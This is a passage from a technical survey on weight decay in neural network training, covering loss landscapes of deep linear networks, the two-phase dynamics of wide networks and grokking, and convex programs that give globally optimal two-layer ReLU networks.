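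For L ≥ 3, the non-zero stationary values of x solve y = x^L + λx^(2−L). The right-hand side is large both when x is small and when x is large, so there are two solutions if y is above a threshold and none if it is below. For λ = 0.01 and L = 3 the threshold is about 0.055. The larger solution is a minimum of the scalar function and the smaller one a maximum, while x = 0 is always a minimum. Chen and colleagues obtain the following classification:

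- A stationary point is a local minimum if every non-zero x is the larger solution and the fitted directions are those with the largest singular values of Y.
- It is a global minimum if, in addition, every direction uses whichever of zero and the larger solution gives the lower value.
- It is a strict saddle if some x is the smaller solution, or if the network fits a direction while leaving out one with a larger singular value.
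- It is a non-strict saddle, with no negative eigenvalue, if the fitted directions are the largest and some x sits exactly where the two solutions merge.

Suppose Y has singular values 1, 0.5 and 0.2, with λ = 0.01, L = 3 and layers at least three wide. The objective then has local minima of rank 0, 1, 2 and 3, where a minimum of rank r fits the directions with the r largest singular values. Only the rank-3 minimum is global. The zero network is thus the extreme case of a family of spurious minima that omit directions worth fitting. In the paper's numerical example with four layers, the objective is 39.47 at a global minimum, 59.31 at a spurious one and 289.07 at a strict saddle.

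Their exact condition for a favourable landscape rules out the merging case. After simplification, it requires

λ₁λ₂⋯λ_L ≠ ((L − 2)/L)^(L−2) · (L/(2L − 2))^(2L−2) · yᵢ^(2L−2)

for each of the largest singular values yᵢ of Y, up to as many as the narrowest layer has neurons. For three equal penalties and y = 1 the excluded value is λ ≈ 0.472, where the non-zero minimum of the scalar example disappears. Only finitely many values of the product are excluded, so almost every choice of penalties satisfies the condition. Every stationary point is then a local minimum or a strict saddle, and gradient descent almost always converges to a local minimum.

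A "favourable" landscape here can still have spurious minima. With three or more layers, the zero network is always a local minimum of the penalised loss, and it is spurious unless the penalty is strong enough to make it optimal. Without the penalty, deep linear networks have non-strict saddles, near which gradient descent can stall. The penalty replaces these with saddles that are easier to leave and with local minima that gradient descent cannot leave.

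### Linear convergence, but to which minimum?

The error bound from the ridge regression section, which Chen and colleagues proved in a companion paper, also gives a local convergence rate. If every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, the bound holds exactly when the product of the penalties differs from the values above for every non-zero singular value of Y. For two layers, the condition is λ₁λ₂ ≠ yᵢ². Gradient descent with a suitable step size then converges linearly once it is close enough to the stationary point it is approaching.

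The constants are explicit and simple near zero. For equal penalties and L ≥ 3, the distance to zero is at most 3√L/(2λ) times the gradient norm. When λ is small, this bound holds within a radius of about (λ/(3y₁))^(1/(L−2)) around zero, where y₁ is the largest singular value of Y. The factor 1/λ also appears in ridge regression, and the radius depends on λ in the same way as the threshold for scalar weights.

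In one of the paper's experiments, gradient descent with λ = 0.0001 trained networks with 2, 4 and 6 layers, starting from small random perturbations of a non-optimal stationary point with an objective of about 0.68. The two-layer network escaped and reached 0.0093, which is essentially the optimum. The networks with 4 and 6 layers stayed at 0.68 even though their gradient norms fell linearly to the stopping tolerance, so a small, steadily shrinking gradient does not show that training has reached a good minimum.

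### Training from random weights

None of these results determines which minimum gradient descent reaches from ordinary random weights. Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*, followed training from such a start for a finite time. Their task is to recover a signal x with d entries from only m < d linear measurements y = Ax. This is possible because all the signals lie in an unknown subspace of dimension s, much smaller than d. A linear network with L layers takes the measurements Y as input and the signals X as targets, and gradient descent minimises

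½‖W_L⋯W₁Y − X‖² + (λ/2)(‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖²).

The training measurements span only an s-dimensional subspace of the m-dimensional measurement space. As in ridge regression, they do not determine how the model maps the remaining directions. For small λ, a global minimiser reconstructs the signals accurately and maps those directions to zero, which removes any noise in them.

The theorem assumes that A changes the squared length of any signal in the subspace by at most 10%. The starting weights are Gaussian with a standard scaling. The hidden width d_w must be at least of order d times the stable rank of X (a measure of effective dimension, at most s) times a polynomial in L and κ. Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value of X, σ_max and σ_min. For an accuracy parameter γ between 0 and 1, the penalty strength is λ = γσ_min²√(m/d), and the step size is at most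 m/(Lσ_max²). With high probability, training then has two phases:

- At the largest allowed step size, the reconstruction error ‖W_L⋯W₁Y − X‖ shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − 1/(32κ²) per step, until it is below 80γ‖X‖/L. The number of steps grows only logarithmically in 1/γ.
- The error then stays below a constant times γ‖X‖ until step T = (2Lκ² log(d_w)/γ)√(d/m). By step T, the part of the network that acts on the free directions has shrunk to d_w^(−C) for some constant C > 0.

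For L = 3, κ = 1, d = 64, m = 32, d_w = 1,000 and γ = 0.01, T is about 5,900 steps. In terms of the step size, T equals 2m log(d_w)/(ηλ), so the length of the second phase scales as 1/(ηλ), like that of the slow phase in ridge regression.

The proof of the first phase adapts an argument for unpenalised linear networks. Wide layers stay close to their starting values, apart from steady shrinkage due to the penalty, so the error contracts almost as it would for a linear model. The second phase relies on the penalty shrinking the first layer faster than the others. The proof uses rescaled weights, for which each step multiplies the first layer by 1 − ηλ/m and the other layers by 1 − ηλ/d_w before the data term acts. The data term has no gradient in the free directions of the first layer, so over T steps they shrink by a factor of about d_w², while the other layers hardly shrink.

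Weight decay helps when the measurements are noisy. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a network trained with weight decay has error of order σ√s, plus terms that vanish as γ shrinks and the width grows. Without weight decay, the error is at least of order σ√d when s is well below m and the network fits its training data closely.

The theorem bounds the reconstruction error and the free-direction component at a finite time. It does not bound the distance to a regularised minimiser, and the estimates in its proof imply that this distance is large. In the two-layer version of the proof, all d singular values of the last layer are still at least 5/7 at the end of the second phase, in the original scaling. A minimiser has at most s non-zero singular values in that layer, so the weights are at least (5/7)√(d − s) away from every minimiser. The network computes nearly the right function, but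 its weights are much larger than they need to be. Laus and colleagues state that they cannot prove that the error stays small for all later steps, so the theorem does not rule out a later collapse towards a minimum whose rank is too low.

Their experiments are more encouraging. With s = 4, m = 32, d = 64, width 1,000 and λ = 0.0001, the relative reconstruction error fell to a similar level at every depth they tried, then rose and levelled off at roughly 20λ. One would expect an error proportional to λ near a good regularised minimiser, though they did not measure the distance to one. Deeper networks removed the free-direction component faster, which the theorem does not explain. With three layers, a larger λ also removed it faster, but left a reconstruction error of about 10λ.

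Random batches may change the outcome. Laus and colleagues describe a result by Wang and Jacot on SGD for linear networks with small weight decay. SGD first finds a solution whose rank is too high, then has a positive probability of dropping to a low-rank one within O(1/(ηλ)) passes over the data. The result does not rule out a low-rank solution that fits the data poorly.

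## Very wide networks: fast fitting, then slow shrinking of the weights

The stationary points of non-linear networks have no simple classification like the one for linear networks. But if a non-linear network is wide enough, training it with weight decay has two phases. In the first, the network fits the data, and training is almost as simple as linear regression. In the second, which lasts a time of order 1/λ, the weights shrink and move far from where they started. If training reaches a regularised minimiser, it does so at the end of the second phase.

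### Why a wide network fits its data

Let r = f(w) − y be the vector of the network's n errors on the training set. For convenience, the loss here is a sum of squared errors instead of an average, so L = ½‖r‖². Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the n outputs with respect to the p weights. The neural tangent kernel is K = JJᵀ. Gradient flow on L moves the weights at the rate dw/dt = −Jᵀr, so the errors change at the rate dr/dt = −Kr.

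If μ > 0 is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of K, then

‖∇L‖² = rᵀKr ≥ μ‖r‖² = 2μL,

which is the PL inequality. The loss therefore falls at least as fast as exp(−2μt) for as long as the bound holds. The PL inequality also limits the length of the path to √(2L(0)/μ), where L(0) is the loss at the start. The bound on the eigenvalue is therefore needed only in a ball of this radius around the starting weights.

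In a wide enough network, the bound holds throughout the ball. Take one hidden layer of m neurons with output (1/√m) Σ aⱼσ(uⱼ·x) and starting weights of order 1. If all the neurons move together, each needs to move only about 1/√m to change the output by an amount of order 1. The total distance is then of order 1, however wide the network is. Liu and colleagues show that in such a ball the second derivatives of the output are of order 1/√m, so the smallest eigenvalue of K changes by an amount of the same order. If this eigenvalue starts at 2μ, it stays above μ in a wide enough network, the weights never leave the ball, and the loss converges linearly to zero.

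*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) extends this to gradient descent with step sizes below 2/(s_min + s_max), where s_min and s_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of K. Throughout training, the network stays close to its linearisation f(w₀) + J₀(w − w₀), where w₀ is the starting point and J₀ is J at w₀. Training in this "kernel regime" is linear least squares on fixed features, the gradients of the output at w₀, so it ends close to the linearised model's interpolator nearest to w₀. That interpolator usually has a much larger norm than the minimum-norm interpolator.

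### The loss floor under a penalty

The gradient of the regularised objective is ∇F = ∇L + λw, so the PL inequality for L gives only

‖∇F‖ ≥ √(2μL) − λ‖w‖.

The right-hand side is positive only while L is above λ²‖w‖²/(2μ). With μ = 1, ‖w‖² = 100 and λ = 0.01, this threshold is 0.005. Below it, the gradient of F might vanish, so the argument no longer guarantees progress. At the threshold, the penalty term (λ/2)‖w‖² is 0.5, a hundred times the loss, and the argument does not control it.

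The floor is a pessimistic estimate of the loss, because most of the weight vector lies in directions that do not affect the training outputs. Suppose that scaling all the weights by c multiplies the output by cᵏ, as in a ReLU network with k layers and no bias terms. Differentiating with respect to c gives Jw = kf(w). *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) uses this identity to write the errors under weight decay as

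dr/dt = −(K + kλI)r − kλy.

If K stayed constant, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s would settle at −kλ/(s + kλ) times the target's component in that direction. Ridge regression with penalty strength kλ gives the same result. With s = 1, k = 2 and λ = 0.01, the remaining error is about 2% of the target. For a target vector of length 1, the loss is about 0.0002, well below 0.005.

### Weight decay shrinks the kernel

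Weight decay shrinks the kernel of a deep network during training. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*, studied the limit of infinite width at a fixed λ. In this limit, fitting the data hardly changes any individual weight, while the penalty shrinks all of them like exp(−λt). If the output scales as the kth power of the weights, its derivatives scale as the power k − 1, so the kernel shrinks like exp(−2(k − 1)λt). The kernel is constant for a linear model, where k is 1, but vanishes for any deeper network, and the data loss can then no longer hold the outputs at their targets.

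For the squared error and k ≥ 2, Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari solved the resulting equation and found that the training outputs eventually tend to zero. Their derivation relies on a conjecture about how wide networks scale, which other work has proved for polynomial activations. For a single direction with eigenvalue 1, k = 2, λ = 0.01 and zero initial output, the solution reaches 97% of the target by time 5, then falls to half the target at about time 220 and to about 1% at time 500.

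This collapse is consistent with minimising the objective, because at a fixed λ the penalty becomes too strong as the width grows. A simple case is the network (1/√m) Σ aⱼσ(uⱼx) with ReLU neurons, trained on the single example x = 1 with target 1. Since |aⱼuⱼ| ≤ ½(aⱼ² + uⱼ²), an output of z requires ‖w‖² ≥ 2√m|z|, so the penalty is at least λ√m|z|. Moving the output from 0 to z reduces the error by at most |z|. The zero network is therefore a global minimiser if m ≥ 1/λ². With this scaling, λ must shrink at least as fast as 1/√m for the minimiser to keep fitting the data.

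At finite width, the outputs do not always decay to zero. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons on 200 handwritten digits, with λ = 0.002. The loss matched the theory until after it had reached its minimum, but the outputs did not then decay to zero.

They also measured how long more ordinary networks take to reach their best test accuracy. With SGD, the number of steps was proportional to 1/(ηλ) over six orders of magnitude of ηλ for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a Wide ResNet, a standard image classifier. Their longest runs took 5,000 passes over the data, compared with the usual 300 or so for the Wide ResNet. In some runs accuracy fell after its peak, so the peak came before convergence. For a fixed training budget, they could predict the best λ to within a factor of ten by choosing it so that accuracy peaks just as the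 budget runs out. Training of a well-tuned network may thus end long before the network reaches a minimiser.

### Penalising the distance from the start

The kernel argument can be repaired by changing the penalty. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, replaced the squared norm with the squared distance from the starting weights:

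½‖f(w) − y‖² + (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖².

(They write λ² where this formula has λ.) For the linearised network this is ridge regression in the variable w − w₀. Gradient descent with step size at most 1/(s_max + λ) converges linearly to its minimiser. If the starting outputs are zero, the prediction at a new input x is

k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹y,

where k(x, X) holds the inner products of the output's gradient at x with its gradients at the training inputs. This predictor is kernel ridge regression. Because w − w₀ starts at zero, it never has a component in a free direction, and the slow phase of ridge regression does not occur.

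Hu and colleagues assumed that the penalised network stays close to its linearisation. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Noise and Initialization in Wide Neural Networks*, proved this for activations that are Lipschitz and have Lipschitz derivatives, which excludes ReLU. Earlier proofs rely on the training error falling to zero, which a penalty prevents. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues instead showed that the gradient of the penalised objective decays exponentially, so the weights move only a bounded distance. With high probability over the random initialisation, both the weights and the predictions stay within order 1/√m of those of the linearised network at all times. Unlike the proof for unpenalised training, this one does not require the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel to be positive.

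The reason is visible in the Hessian of the penalised objective,

JᵀJ + Σ rᵢ∇²fᵢ + λI.

The first term has no negative eigenvalues, the second is of order 1/√m near the start, and the third adds curvature λ in every direction. In a wide enough network the objective is therefore strongly convex near w₀. The objective at any minimiser is no higher than at w₀, so every minimiser lies within √(2L(w₀)/λ) of w₀. Gradient flow never raises the objective, so it stays within the same distance of w₀. Once the network is wide enough for the objective to be strongly convex throughout the ball of this radius around w₀, there is exactly one global minimiser and gradient flow converges to it linearly. The required width grows at least like 1/λ².

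Ordinary weight decay adds the same λI to the Hessian as a penalty on the distance from w₀, so its objective is just as convex near w₀, but its minimiser is not near w₀. With starting weights of order 1, ‖w₀‖ is about √p, and the penalty pulls the weights over a distance that grows with the size of the network. The weights leave the region where the estimates hold long before they reach the minimiser.

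The repaired guarantee is nearly as complete as the one for ridge regression, but it applies to a different problem. That problem's minimiser depends on the random starting weights w₀, which the training program has to store. As λ → 0, the solution tends to the interpolator nearest w₀, as in least squares without a penalty, rather than the one with the smallest norm. The features also stay fixed at their random starting values, so the network can do no more than a kernel method.

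Related methods can still work well in networks that the theory does not cover. Hu and colleagues proved that, for the linearised network, giving each training example its own trainable offset produces the same weights at every step as the distance penalty. They also used these offsets to train ResNet-34, an image classifier, on data with 60% wrong labels. Trained with squared error, the network reached 83.9% test accuracy, compared with 78.7% for early stopping. They note that this network is probably outside the kernel regime, so their theorem does not explain the result.

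### Adding noise to balance the decay

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks*, kept ordinary weight decay and added random noise to every gradient step. They studied two-layer networks of infinite width in continuous time, describing the network by the distribution p of its neurons' weights, which starts as a standard Gaussian p₀. Without any data, the decay would shrink each neuron's weights and the noise would spread them out. They chose the noise level so that the two effects balance exactly at p₀. The distribution would then stay at p₀, even though each neuron's weights would stop depending on their starting values.

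With data, the dynamics minimise L(p) + λ·KL(p‖p₀). Here L is the average squared error, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from p₀. The output carries a scaling factor α, and a large α plays the part that a large width plays in the kernel argument. Let s be the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix at the start, divided by n. For a large enough α, they proved that

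L ≤ 2 exp(−2α²st) + Cλ²/(α²s²) at all times t,

where C depends on the input dimension and the activation. The proof shows that p stays close enough to p₀ for the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix to remain at least half its starting value. It requires a smooth activation with bounded values and derivatives, such as tanh, and a positive smallest eigenvalue at the start. For inputs of unit length, the eigenvalue is positive if no two of them are parallel. Chen and colleagues estimate that α must then grow like n³ times the input dimension, up to logarithmic factors.

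Individual weights no longer have to stay near their starting values, but the result is again a bound on the training loss with a floor proportional to λ². Chen and colleagues also bound the KL divergence, which limits the whole penalised objective to order λ/α² at late times. The minimum may be smaller than this bound, so the bound does not show that the objective approaches it. The noise also changes the problem, since the minimiser is now a distribution that stays close to p₀.

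### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

Wei and colleagues showed that staying in the kernel regime can be a disadvantage. They constructed inputs with d coordinates, of which only the first two carry information about the label. These two are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) if the label is +1, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) if it is −1. The other d − 2 coordinates are random signs. Four ReLU neurons are enough to compute |x₁| − |x₂|, which equals the label.

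If the network has at least four hidden neurons, a global minimiser of the logistic loss with a small penalty on the squared norm has test error of order √(d/n), so it needs a number of examples proportional to d. With fewer than about d² examples, every predictor built from the neural tangent kernel has test error above a fixed constant. The kernel combines a very large number of random features and cannot concentrate on the few useful ones, whereas the regularised network can align its neurons with the first two coordinates.

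The theorem compares solutions but does not show that gradient descent finds the better one. Wei and colleagues prove convergence to the better solution only for a modified algorithm at infinite width. They also trained ordinary two-layer networks on 200 examples from a different synthetic task, starting from large weights. These networks reached zero training error within 50 steps. After 20,000 steps, those trained with λ = 0.0005 had higher test accuracy and larger margins than those trained without a penalty. Neurons in the penalised networks had also switched between active and inactive on individual examples far more often, a sign that these networks had left the kernel regime.

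### Moving along the set of solutions

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, described what happens after the network has fitted its data. They considered gradient flow on F from a fixed starting point as λ → 0, for a general training loss and without any condition on the width. They make two assumptions:

- The loss is smooth (three continuous derivatives, the third locally Lipschitz) and belongs to a broad class that includes polynomials, exponentials and their combinations. Gradient flow on the unpenalised loss stays bounded, and therefore converges to a single point.
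- The connected set of stationary points containing this limit is a smooth manifold M, a curve or surface without corners or crossings. At every point of M, the Hessian is zero along M and has eigenvalues of at least some fixed η > 0 in the directions across it.

The first assumption rules out ReLU networks, whose loss has kinks, and classification with separable data, where the weights diverge without a penalty. The second makes every point of M a local minimum of L and is equivalent to a PL inequality near M.

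Under these assumptions training has two phases. Over any fixed length of time, the penalised path converges to the unpenalised one as λ → 0. The distance between them is at most a constant times λt·exp(ct), where c bounds the curvature of the loss. At time ln(1/λ)/(2c) this distance is still only of order √λ·ln(1/λ), and the weights have almost reached M. In the second phase, time has to be measured in units of 1/λ. With τ = λt, the path converges to the solution of

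dw/dτ = −P(w)w,

where P(w) is the projection onto the directions along M. This is gradient flow on ½‖w‖² restricted to M: the weights move along the set of solutions in the direction that lowers their norm fastest.

The proof uses the map Φ that takes each point near M to the limit of unpenalised gradient flow from that point. Moving along −∇L does not change this limit, so the loss gradient has no effect on Φ(w), however large it is compared with λw. Only the penalty changes Φ(w), and the derivative of Φ at a point w on M is P(w).

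The model with output ab and target 1 shows both phases. From (2, 0), unpenalised gradient flow keeps a² − b² at 4 and reaches the curve ab = 1 at about (2.06, 0.49), where the squared norm is 4.47. Under the slow equation, a² − b² then decays as exp(−2λt) along the curve, the same rate that held exactly for the penalised flow in the section on linear networks. With λ = 0.01, the squared norm falls to about 2.07 after 100 units of time, close to its minimum of 2 at (1, 1).

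In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) independently reached a similar description. The penalised objective never increases, so a path that starts at zero loss always has L ≤ (λ/2)‖w₀‖² and stays close to the zero-loss set when λ is small. Near that set, the loss gradient is nearly perpendicular to the set and does not interfere with movement along it. Musat also proved that, for a smooth enough network and almost every choice of targets, the zero-loss set has no singular points. This makes the manifold assumption more plausible but does not give the uniform bound η on the curvature.

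The slow equation also implies that ‖w‖² decreases at the rate 2λ‖P(w)w‖². *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) uses a simpler rule, in which each step after fitting multiplies ‖w‖² by about (1 − ηλ)², where η is now the step size. This rule is accurate while the weight vector lies almost entirely along M, as it does at first in a very wide network. It must fail later because P(w)w tends to zero as the weights approach the end of the slow phase.

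### Where the slow phase ends

The slow phase lowers the norm, but it need not end at the minimum-norm interpolator. Boursier and colleagues considered the weights reached after infinite training time at each λ, and proved that every limit point of these weights as λ → 0 is a KKT point of the problem of minimising ‖w‖² on M. At such a point w is perpendicular to M, so small movements along M do not change the norm to first order. The point may be a local minimum of the norm on M, a saddle or even a maximum. If the slow flow converges to a strict local minimum of the norm on M, then the trained weights converge to that minimum as λ → 0.

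Even then the result may not be a global minimiser, because the weights cannot leave the part of the solution set that they reached in the first phase. Suppose a model with two weights has output w₁² + w₁ and the target is 2. The solutions form two separate lines, w₁ = 1 and w₁ = −2. From any start with w₁ < −½, the first phase leads to the second line, and the slow phase then takes w₂ to zero. Training ends near (−2, 0), where the objective is about 2λ, whereas at (1, 0) it is λ/2. This example satisfies all the assumptions. The norm can also have several local minima on a single connected piece of a curved manifold. In addition, M may consist of local minima of L that do not fit the data.

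The theorem does not give the rate at which the description becomes accurate as λ shrinks, or a value of λ below which it is accurate. But the time needed is of order 1/λ, because the weights move at a speed proportional to λ over a distance that does not shrink with λ.

### Delayed generalisation

These two phases extend the explanation of grokking in ridge regression to non-linear models. The first phase often ends close to a kernel solution, which has large weights and generalises badly. The test error then falls during the slow phase if solutions with smaller norm predict better. The theorem covers the change in norm, but whether this improves predictions depends on the task.

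An earlier theorem by Lyu and colleagues linked grokking to a departure from the kernel regime. According to Boursier and colleagues, that result requires a homogeneous network and very large starting weights, with λ tied to their scale. It shows that the weights are near a KKT point at some late time, but does not cover what happens afterwards. The newer theorem requires neither homogeneity nor large starting weights, and it describes the path in between.

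Other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay or any other penalty in classification, where the logistic loss keeps changing the weights after the model classifies every training example correctly. For regression, Boursier and colleagues know of no case without weight decay. This fits the theory, since unpenalised gradient flow stops once it reaches an interpolator.

In one experiment, they recovered a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half its entries. They wrote it as a product UVᵀ of two 20 × 10 factors and trained these with λ = 0.001. The training loss was close to zero by time 1, but the product had too many large singular values and predicted the missing entries badly. From about time 100, all but three singular values began to decay. By about time 10,000, the product matched the true matrix.

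The theorem can describe the drift towards low rank, but not how training reaches a low-rank solution. Boursier and colleagues verified the manifold assumption for much wider factors, with as many columns as the matrix has rows and columns combined, and only where the two factors, stacked vertically, form an invertible matrix. The low-rank solutions that the slow phase approaches violate this invertibility condition, and Boursier and colleagues leave the treatment of such points open.

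They also trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons on ten points from a sum of three ReLU functions, again with λ = 0.001. By time 1 it fitted the points, but with a function that generalised poorly. By about time 100,000 it had reached a solution with a much lower norm, few kinks and a much smaller test error. Musat tested the direction of movement more directly, in small ReLU networks trained on modular addition. Agreement between the weight updates and the direction that lowers the norm fastest along the zero-loss set was highest while test performance was improving. Both experiments suggest that the two-phase picture extends to ReLU networks, where the smoothness assumption fails.

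## Two-layer ReLU networks solved as a convex program

Training a wide network can end at weights that fit the data but have a larger norm than necessary. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, we can compute a regularised minimiser without following the training path. Pilanci and Ergen (2020) proved in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* that if the network is wide enough, its regularised objective has the same minimum as a convex problem. A solution of the convex problem also gives the weights of a globally optimal network.

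### From neurons to activation patterns

Let neuron j have incoming weights uⱼ and outgoing weight aⱼ, let the rows of X be the n training inputs, and write (z)₊ for max(0, z), applied to each entry. As in the last section, the loss is a sum of squared errors:

F = ½‖Σⱼ aⱼ(Xuⱼ)₊ − y‖² + (λ/2) Σⱼ (‖uⱼ‖² + aⱼ²).

The first step is to rescale each neuron so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norm, as they do at any regularised minimiser. Its penalty is then λ|aⱼ|‖uⱼ‖. If v = |aⱼ|uⱼ, the neuron contributes (Xv)₊ or −(Xv)₊ to the outputs, depending on the sign of aⱼ, and adds λ‖v‖ to the penalty. The penalty is now a sum of norms instead of squared norms, which favours solutions where most of the vectors are zero.

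The second step removes the ReLU. A neuron's activation pattern is the set of training points on which it is on. We write it as a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for each of these points and a 0 for the others. For every v with pattern D, (Xv)₊ = DXv, which is linear in v. These vectors satisfy the linear inequalities (2D − I)Xv ≥ 0, which require xᵢ·v ≥ 0 where the neuron is on and xᵢ·v ≤ 0 where it is off. With n training points there are finitely many patterns, D₁, …, D_P.

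The third step merges neurons. If two neurons have the same pattern and the same output sign, a single neuron with the sum of their vectors gives the same training outputs. The sum still satisfies the inequalities, and by the triangle inequality its norm is no larger than the two norms together. Each pattern therefore needs at most one vector vᵢ with positive output and one vector wᵢ with negative output. The result is the convex program

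minimise ½‖Σᵢ DᵢX(vᵢ − wᵢ) − y‖² + λ Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖)

subject to (2Dᵢ − I)Xvᵢ ≥ 0 and (2Dᵢ − I)Xwᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

Each non-zero vᵢ in a solution becomes a neuron in the recovered network, with incoming weights vᵢ/√‖vᵢ‖ and outgoing weight √‖vᵢ‖. Each non-zero wᵢ becomes a neuron with incoming weights wᵢ/√‖wᵢ‖ and outgoing weight −√‖wᵢ‖.

The three steps turn a network of any width into a candidate solution of the convex program whose objective is no higher than the network's. Converting a solution of the convex program back into a network takes one neuron for each non-zero vector in the solution. Pilanci and Ergen show that some optimal solution has at most n + 1 non-zero vectors, because the training outputs form a vector in n dimensions, where any weighted average of many vectors is also a weighted average of at most n + 1 of them. The two problems therefore have the same minimum when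 the network has at least n + 1 hidden neurons, and often when it has fewer. The result extends to other convex losses, including the logistic loss.

### Three points on a line

Take the inputs 1, 2 and −1 with targets 1, 2 and −1, no bias term, and λ = 0.1. A neuron with a positive incoming weight is on at the first two points, and one with a negative incoming weight is on only at the third. The program therefore has four unknown numbers: v₁, w₁ ≥ 0 for the first pattern and v₂, w₂ ≤ 0 for the second. Only the differences p = v₁ − w₁ and q = v₂ − w₂ affect the outputs, and at a solution one member of each pair is zero. It remains to minimise

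½(p − 1)² + ½(2p − 2)² + 0.1|p| + ½(1 − q)² + 0.1|q|.

Setting the derivatives to zero gives p = 0.98 and q = 0.9, so v₁ = 0.98, w₂ = −0.9 and the other two variables are zero. Both weights of the first neuron are √0.98 ≈ 0.990, and both weights of the second are −√0.9 ≈ −0.949. The network outputs 0.98, 1.96 and −0.9, and its objective value is 0.194.

A single neuron cannot match this, because it outputs zero for all inputs on one side of zero. Its lowest objective is 0.599, which it reaches by fitting the two positive inputs. The minima therefore agree from width 2 onwards, which is below the general bound of n + 1 = 4.

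Pilanci and Ergen's own proof uses the dual problem, which maximises z·y − ½‖z‖² over all vectors z with |z·(Xu)₊| ≤ λ for every u of norm 1. Every such z gives a lower bound on the objective of every network. In the example, let z be the vector of residuals, (0.02, 0.04, −0.1). Then z·(Xu)₊ is 0.02 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.1 for u = 1 and −0.1 for u = −1, so z satisfies the constraint. The bound is 0.2 − 0.006 = 0.194, so no network of any width has a lower objective. The duality gap is zero for these two-layer networks once the width reaches n + 1, whereas for a general neural network it may be positive at every width.

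### The number of patterns

The cost of the program depends on P. If the inputs span a space of dimension r, the rank of the data, then

P ≤ 2[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In one dimension this is 2, as in the example. For a fixed rank, P is polynomial in n, but the exponent grows with the rank. Pilanci and Ergen bound the running time of a standard interior-point solver by order d³r³(n/r)^(3r), where d is the input dimension.

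Solving the full convex program is practical only for data of very low rank. In *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, Kim and Pilanci (2024) estimate that 300 examples in 10 dimensions require about 30¹⁰, or 6 × 10¹⁴, variables, leaving out constant factors. For inputs in general position, the bound on the number of activation patterns, P, is exact and gives almost 10¹⁷.

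### Sampling the patterns

Pilanci and Ergen suggested drawing random vectors g, recording the activation pattern of each, and solving the program with those patterns alone. Leaving out patterns can only raise the minimum. Kim and Pilanci proved a bound on how much: with high probability, the minimum of the sampled program is at most C√(log 2n) times the true one. They assume that

- the entries of X are independent standard Gaussians;
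- the ratio c = n/d is a constant of at least 1, and d is sufficiently large;
- the number of sampled patterns is at least 160(√c + 1)² log(n/δ), where δ is an allowed failure probability, and at least half the number of neurons in an optimal network.

For a network of width m, an interior-point solver takes on the order of d³m³ operations, which is polynomial in both the dimension and n.

Even a logarithmic factor gives a weak guarantee when the network can interpolate the data. The minimum of F is then of order λ, so a factor of K allows a network that fits the data perfectly with K times the smallest possible squared norm. The constants are also large. The proof gives a C above 200 even when n = d, and with 300 examples in 10 dimensions the theorem requires at least 38,000 patterns. In practice far fewer seem to be enough. In Kim and Pilanci's experiment of that size, solving a relaxed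 problem with about 30 neurons optimised the objective well.

### Faster solvers

Even with sampled patterns, the inequality constraints make the program slow to solve. In *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci (2022) first drop these constraints. Each pair vᵢ, wᵢ then merges into one unconstrained vector, and the problem becomes a group lasso, a standard form of penalised linear regression. This corresponds to training a "gated" ReLU network, in which fixed vectors determine when each neuron is active. Their accelerated solver, R-FISTA, gets within ε of the optimal objective value in order 1/√ε iterations, whereas simple subgradient methods need order 1/ε².

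A gated solution can be turned back into an ordinary ReLU network by writing each vector as a difference of two vectors that satisfy the constraints. The training outputs stay the same, but the penalty grows. If the training inputs are linearly independent, which requires n ≤ d, the penalty at most doubles. Otherwise, no fixed factor bounds the increase for all data sets. Mishkin and colleagues therefore built a second solver, an augmented Lagrangian method, that handles the constraints directly.

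They compared both solvers with SGD and Adam on 438 problems, made from 73 small public data sets and six penalty strengths. They counted a problem as solved if the objective was at most twice the lowest value that any method found, which is a loose criterion. R-FISTA solved half of the gated problems about a hundred times faster than SGD or Adam. On the ordinary ReLU problems, the augmented Lagrangian method solved 25% more than the best alternative. The gated model trained by R-FISTA reached 97.6% test accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST, against 98.0% with Adam. On the CIFAR-10 photographs it reached 56.4%, against 54.3% for the best of the usual optimisers. Both accuracies are low by the standards of deep networks, and the comparison concerns only the optimiser.

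### Deeper networks and other activations

The rescaling step works because multiplying all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network by t multiplies both its output and its penalty by t². With three penalised layers, the output scales as t³ while the penalty still scales as t². The penalty on a chain of three weights with product s is then at least (3/2)λ|s|^(2/3), which is not a convex function of s. The same mismatch causes the local minimum at zero in deep linear networks.

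*Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2021) avoids this mismatch by changing the training problem. Its network is a sum of parallel three-layer sub-networks, each with a single neuron in its second hidden layer. The norm of each first-layer matrix may not exceed 1, and the penalty covers only the last two layers. With enough sub-networks (at most n + 1 are needed), training again has an exact convex form. The computational complexity is of order d³m₁³n^(3(m₁+1)r), where m₁ is the number of first-layer neurons in each sub-network and r is the rank of the data, so it grows as n²⁴ for m₁ = 3 and r = 2.

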